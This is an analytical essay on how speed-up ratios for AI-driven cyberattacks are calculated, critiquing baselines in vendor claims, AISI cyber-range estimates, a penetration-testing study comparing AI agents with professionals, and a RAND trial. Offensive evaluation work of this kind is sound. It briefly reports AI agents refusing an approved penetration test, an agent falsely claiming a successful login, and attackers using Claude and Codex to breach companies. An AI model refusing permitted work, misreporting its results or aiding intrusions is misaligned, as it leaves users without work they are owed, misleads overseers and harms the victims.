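Defenders need to know how many minutes an attack takes, but many claims about AI attacks are about how many times faster the AI is than a person. This speed-up ratio is the baseline (the time without AI) divided by the AI's time. The baseline affects the ratio as much as the AI's time does, but testers usually put far less work into establishing it.

### Where "100x" comes from

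In its post on the 25-minute simulation, Palo Alto Networks claims a "100x increase in speed" without showing the calculation. The post gives the average time to exfiltration in real incidents as nine days in 2021 and two days in 2024. Two days is 2,880 minutes, about 115 times as long as the simulation, so the claim is probably based on the 2024 average. Other figures from the company's cases give very different ratios.

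| Real incidents used as the baseline | Time to exfiltration | Divided by 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 average | 9 days | 518 |
| 2024 average | 2 days | 115 |
| Fastest quarter in 2024 | Up to 285 minutes | At most 11.4 |
| Fastest fifth in 2024 | Under 1 hour | At most 2.4 |

Some attackers in the fastest fifth may have needed less than 25 minutes, in which case the simulation was slower than they were.

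None of these ratios isolates the effect of AI, because the real times also include pauses, hand-offs and obstacles that a laboratory exercise lacks. Suppose a skilled red team without AI had needed four hours for Unit 42's exercise. The ratio of 115 would then split into two parts:

- 48 hours ÷ 4 hours = 12, the difference between a real attack and a laboratory exercise
- 4 hours ÷ 25 minutes = 9.6, the difference between people and AI

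If the red team had needed only 50 minutes without AI, AI would account for a factor of two and the laboratory conditions for a factor of about 58. Palo Alto Networks published no manual run of the exercise, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference is due to AI.

### Measured, estimated and borrowed baselines

The best baseline comes from timing people as they attack the same network as the AI, from the same starting point and with the same goal. An expert's estimate of how long people would need is weaker because the expert can be wrong. An average from real incidents is weaker still because the targets, goals and attackers all differ from those in the test.

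AISI timed human experts on over a third of its shorter security tasks. For the rest, it relies on expert estimates, which it says could be too high or too low. The longest task takes a person about 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six, which are the closest in length to a whole attack.

Even people who know the work well can misjudge how much human effort it takes. When AISI used AI to look for weaknesses in one of its own systems, having a model analyse the source code seemed to need little human time because it was easy to set up. It ended up needing the most, because only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports were important. Unit 42's estimate that people would have needed two weeks for an attack that took under ten hours could be just as far off, in either direction.

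Baselines also go out of date. Hack The Box, which runs hacking contests, reports in *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* that the median time at which teams solved a challenge fell from 26.1 hours after the start in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026. Dividing the 2024 median by an AI time therefore gives a ratio almost twice as high as dividing the 2026 median by it. The company warns that the fall is only a rough guide because the mix of challenges changed. It also credits AI for the improvement, so a "human" time recorded in 2026 may already include help from a model.

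### Fourteen hours or twenty

AISI has published two estimates of how long a person would need to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives an estimate of 14 hours for a human expert in its abstract. AISI's April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview gives 20 hours. The post refers readers to the earlier study for a description of the cyber range, but AISI doesn't explain the difference between the estimates in either publication.

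AISI may have revised its estimate. The 14 hours are for "a human expert" and the 20 hours for "humans", so the second figure could also allow for less skilled people. The endpoint could have changed too, since accounts of the final goal differ. A longer attack is the least likely explanation, because the attack has 32 steps in every account. Without an explanation from AISI, it is safest to treat the baseline as 14 to 20 hours. A speed-up ratio based on 20 hours is 43% higher than one based on 14.

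Using 20 hours instead of 14 for the human expert's time can change the conclusion about cost. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley used the 14-hour figure to argue that a human expert would be cheaper than Mythos Preview and at least as quick. Bowley estimates that each of the model's runs cost $880, or $2,900 to $3,500 per success with three successes in ten. An expert charging $125 to $190 an hour would cost about $1,750 to $2,660 for 14 hours, but $2,500 to $3,800 for 20 hours, which is no longer clearly cheaper than the model.

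The $880 is probably too high as well. Bowley starts with an Opus 4.6 run that used 100 million tokens and cost about $80, multiplies that cost by five for Mythos Preview's higher price, and adds more for the extra tokens the harder steps would need. But AISI also capped Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens, so a run should have cost no more than about $400, or $1,330 per success. That is less than the expert would cost under either estimate, even though Bowley assumes the expert never fails.

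Bowley's point about speed is better supported. According to Bowley, AISI's paper reports that the best Opus 4.6 run took about ten hours to complete steps estimated to take an expert roughly six. That is a speed-up ratio of 0.6, which means the agent was slower than the estimate for an expert.

### Five hours against five months

Some of the press compared the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy with the months of work that went into the network, rather than with the length of another attack. Benchmark.pl (2026) ran the Polish headline *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* ("ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it"). Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, similarly compared five months of work on the network with five hours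 of testing.

AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy network, so comparing that with an AI's attack time compares building a test with passing it, as Thesis9 points out. Five months is about 3,650 hours, nearly 700 times as long as the fastest run. A human team that broke into the network in six hours would get a ratio of about 600 by the same method, because the building time is the same whoever attacks. A usable baseline would be the time a human red team needs from the same starting position. AISI tested three models on the range and, Zorz reports, did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

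### Ten professionals on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested people and AI agents on the same live network. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in the roughly 8,000-machine computer science networks of a large research university. Each professional got an ordinary student account, an attack machine and four days of access, and agreed to spend about ten hours on the work.

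The team also built its own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, writes instructions for each one, and has a separate component check their findings before submitting them. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the agents and a mixture of models as supervisor. Both ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten hours, to match the professionals.

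| | Findings submitted | Valid | Rank by score (of 15) | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, average | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1st to 13th | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 2nd | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 7th | $18 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 11th | Not given |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 14th | Not given |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 15th | Not given |

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and a harness called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo, which had succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated networks, did not get past its early scanning.

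The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals in a ranking that rewards severe or technically difficult findings. By number of valid findings, it would have come third, because two professionals found 13 each. Only 2 of the professionals' 71 submissions (3%) were invalid, compared with 18% for the mixed version of ARTEMIS and 45% for the GPT-5 version. In one invalid report, ARTEMIS claimed a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page.

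Lin and colleagues highlight that an AI agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version placed seventh and got nearly half its findings wrong, and the version that placed second cost $59 an hour. The $60 figure is an average American salary divided by working hours, while Lin and colleagues paid closer to $200 an hour in the study. The AI figures also leave out the cost of the team member who watched the agents the whole time and could stop them.

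Lin and colleagues tested what each participant could find in about ten hours, not how long exfiltration took. Nobody had to reach a particular database or copy data out. University IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The team also considers the sample too small for meaningful statistical tests.

A speed-up ratio calculated from these results could easily be misleading. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes with four valid findings, a rate of at least 12 an hour. The professionals averaged about 0.7 an hour, so Codex was at least 17 times faster by this measure. But it scored lower than eight of them, because agents like Codex mostly reported what a scanning program could have found and then stopped, while the professionals went on to harder problems.

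The recorded hours did not cover the same amount of work either. The professional who ranked first had done a lot of outside reconnaissance before receiving the attack machine. ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.8 agents at once, and up to eight, while one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Working in parallel lets an attacker get more done before the defenders react, but it also means that ten hours of ARTEMIS involved far more than ten hours of agent work.

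The comparison also depends on which systems the network contains. Eight professionals found a serious flaw in a system that they controlled through a graphical web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose page the professionals' browsers refused to open. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may have less trouble with graphical pages.

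### RAND's trial with human participants

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The team gave security challenges, including three complete attack chains, to 157 participants, some of them novices and some with technical backgrounds. Half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

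On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder ones, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The speed figures cover only people who finished, so randomisation no longer fully ensures that the two groups are comparable. If AI enables some weaker novices to finish who would otherwise have given up, they probably finish late and raise the AI group's average time, while similar novices without AI drop out of the comparison. The true speed-up may therefore be larger than 2.2. Refusals also reduce the measured speed-up, because half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those people needed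 three or more follow-ups.

Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. A person restarted stuck processes but supplied no expertise. The human participants had worked for up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. Their times on those challenges are censored, meaning that only a minimum is known, so the agent was more than eight times faster on them than a typical participant.

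That ratio is better evidence than Palo Alto Networks' hundredfold figure because its baseline was measured. But it compares an agent with novices and technical users, many of whom were using older AI models themselves. An experienced red team might also have finished in an hour. RAND timed participants solving challenges, so neither of its studies measured how long it takes to exfiltrate data from a company-like network.

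### How contests depend on the finishing time

Contests compare humans and AI on the same tasks, but the ranking can depend on when the contest ends. In June 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in a contest against about 180 teams from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and dropped to 39th.

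In a larger contest, described in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams with human oversight had 72 hours for 36 challenges. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Teams apparently chose whether to enter with AI, so the AI teams may have been better prepared to begin with.

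### Why ordinary automation needs its own baseline

A person typing commands is a slow baseline, and attackers stopped relying on typing long before language models existed. Worms, for example, are programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next without anyone at the keyboard. Ordinary scripts are also fast, like the one that sent the burst of requests Elastic found.

Suppose a person needs ten hours to attack a test network, an AI agent needs 40 minutes, and a script written for that network needs two minutes. The agent is 15 times faster than the person but 20 times slower than the script. If a report gave only the first ratio, readers could attribute the speed to AI without learning that ordinary automation is faster.

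The two minutes the script took don't include the time someone spent writing it, and AI may save more time on that writing than during the attack. The defence-technology association AFCEA describes a system that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Anthropic built to help defenders re-enact known attacks. A person enters a description of an attack, and Claude prepares the steps for Caldera, an existing program for rehearsing cyberattacks. Reproducing an attack this way takes hours instead of weeks.

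A script also fails when the network isn't what its author expected, whereas an agent can read the error and try something else. So the useful comparison is on networks that are new to both. If the script gets into 5 of 20 such networks and the agent into 14, the agent's advantage is that it can attack more targets, even if the script is quicker on the 5 where it works.

### Why a faster stage may barely shorten the attack

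A speed-up ratio for one stage, even if correct, doesn't apply to the whole attack. In a 48-hour attack, for example, AI might speed up 40 hours of the work but not the other eight, perhaps because the attacker is waiting for someone to open a phishing message or for data to copy. If the 40 hours of work go 100 times faster, they take 24 minutes. The whole attack then takes 8.4 hours, which is about 5.7 times faster (48 ÷ 8.4).

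| Speed-up of the 40 hours | Time for the whole attack | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 28 h | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 12 h | 4.0 |
| 100 times | 8.4 h | 5.7 |
| Instant | 8 h | 6.0 |

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share f of the original time by a factor s, then

overall ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is 40/48, so the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f) = 6, however fast the AI gets. For a 48-hour attack to become 100 times faster overall, all of it, including the waiting and copying, would have to fit into 29 minutes.

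The formula assumes that the stages happen one after another. An attacker who runs several agents can start copying files while still searching for more, so some of the eight hours overlaps with other work. AI could also remove a wait, for example by finding a way in that doesn't require phishing.

### What a fair trial would look like

A fair trial would have four groups attack the same kind of network.

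| Group | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| People without AI | The baseline for the next two groups |
| People with AI | How much AI helps a human attacker |
| AI agent alone | How an agent compares with the people it might replace |
| Script | How much a language model adds to ordinary automation |

All four start with the same access and the same goal, such as copying a named set of files out of the network. They have the same attack tools and internet access. The testers record when the first and last bytes leave the network, stop every run after the same elapsed time, and report failed runs too.

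The testers freeze the harness and the script before building the networks, because the networks have to be new to everyone. They then assign attackers to networks at random and vary the order, because people improve with practice and get tired. No person attacks the same network twice, because someone who has found the route will remember it, whereas testers can erase an agent's memory between runs.

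How much faster an AI agent appears than a person depends on whether the person's breaks are counted. A person who needs 14 hours and works eight hours a day finishes 30 hours after starting, including a 16-hour break. An agent that takes seven hours is therefore twice as fast in hours worked and more than four times as fast in elapsed time. Defenders care about elapsed time, while someone estimating labour savings needs the hours worked. A trial should report both, or let people work in shifts, as a criminal group could.

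The number of attackers depends on how large a speed-up the testers want to detect. For times that vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, a standard approximation for the number of completed runs in each group is

n ≈ 15.7 × σ² ÷ (ln r)²

where r is the speed-up ratio, ln is the natural logarithm and σ measures how widely the logarithms of the times vary. This gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. If σ is 1, so that a typical run takes between about a third of the median time and three times the median, the numbers are as follows.

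| True speed-up ratio | Completed runs needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 139 |
| 2.2 | 26 |
| 5 | 7 |

On this assumption, RAND had little chance of confirming a 1.4-fold speed-up among technical participants, since it had only 157 participants in all and many didn't finish. A hundredfold speed-up would be obvious from a handful of runs. A company that claims a speed-up that large could test the claim cheaply by having a few of its own staff repeat the exercise without AI.

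Larger trials are feasible too. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR3* (2025), from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, describes an experiment in which 20 red-team members each attacked a simulated company network for two eight-hour days. The experiment was designed to study how attackers make decisions, but the same set-up could provide the human timings for a comparison with AI. Hiring 26 professionals at $2,000 each, the rate Lin and colleagues paid, would cost $52,000.

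### Do attackers need a fair trial?

Criminals can choose weak targets, reuse stolen passwords and combine AI with scripts, even if this would make a comparison with manual attacks unfair. A fast attack is equally useful to them whether the speed comes from the AI or the script. Lin and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between AI and people miss the greatest added risk, which is the speed and efficiency of capable agents that an attacker can run in large numbers.

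The harm can grow enormously even when the speed-up ratio is 1, meaning that an agent takes as long as a person. A person who needs 14 hours per victim and works 40 hours a week can attack almost three victims a week. Fifty agents that also need 14 hours each, but work around the clock, can attack 600. Timing a single attack would not reveal this increase. At the roughly $10 an hour that agents cost on Zero Energy, each attack would cost about $140. Many would fail, and the criminals would still have to negotiate with every victim who wanted to pay.

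Some attackers have no manual time to compare with. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers at OALABS recovered from a server the attacker had used. The attacker often gave only vague instructions and left Claude to find the weaknesses and write the attack code. AI made the attacks possible for someone who could not have broken into these companies by hand.

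*The Offensive Frontier*, a report by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the American government, reports that only one of the 18 models tested could carry out a complete attack, but argues that models able to do only part of an intrusion still greatly reduce the time and expertise an attacker needs. Amdahl's law limits how much time this saves, but not how much expertise. If AI takes over the only part that needed an expert, far more people can carry out the attack, even if it takes as long as before.

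A security team can set its response times from the AI time alone. The ratio of manual to AI time is needed to support claims about how much AI changed attacks, such as that it made them 100 times faster or that it explains why attack times have fallen in real incidents.
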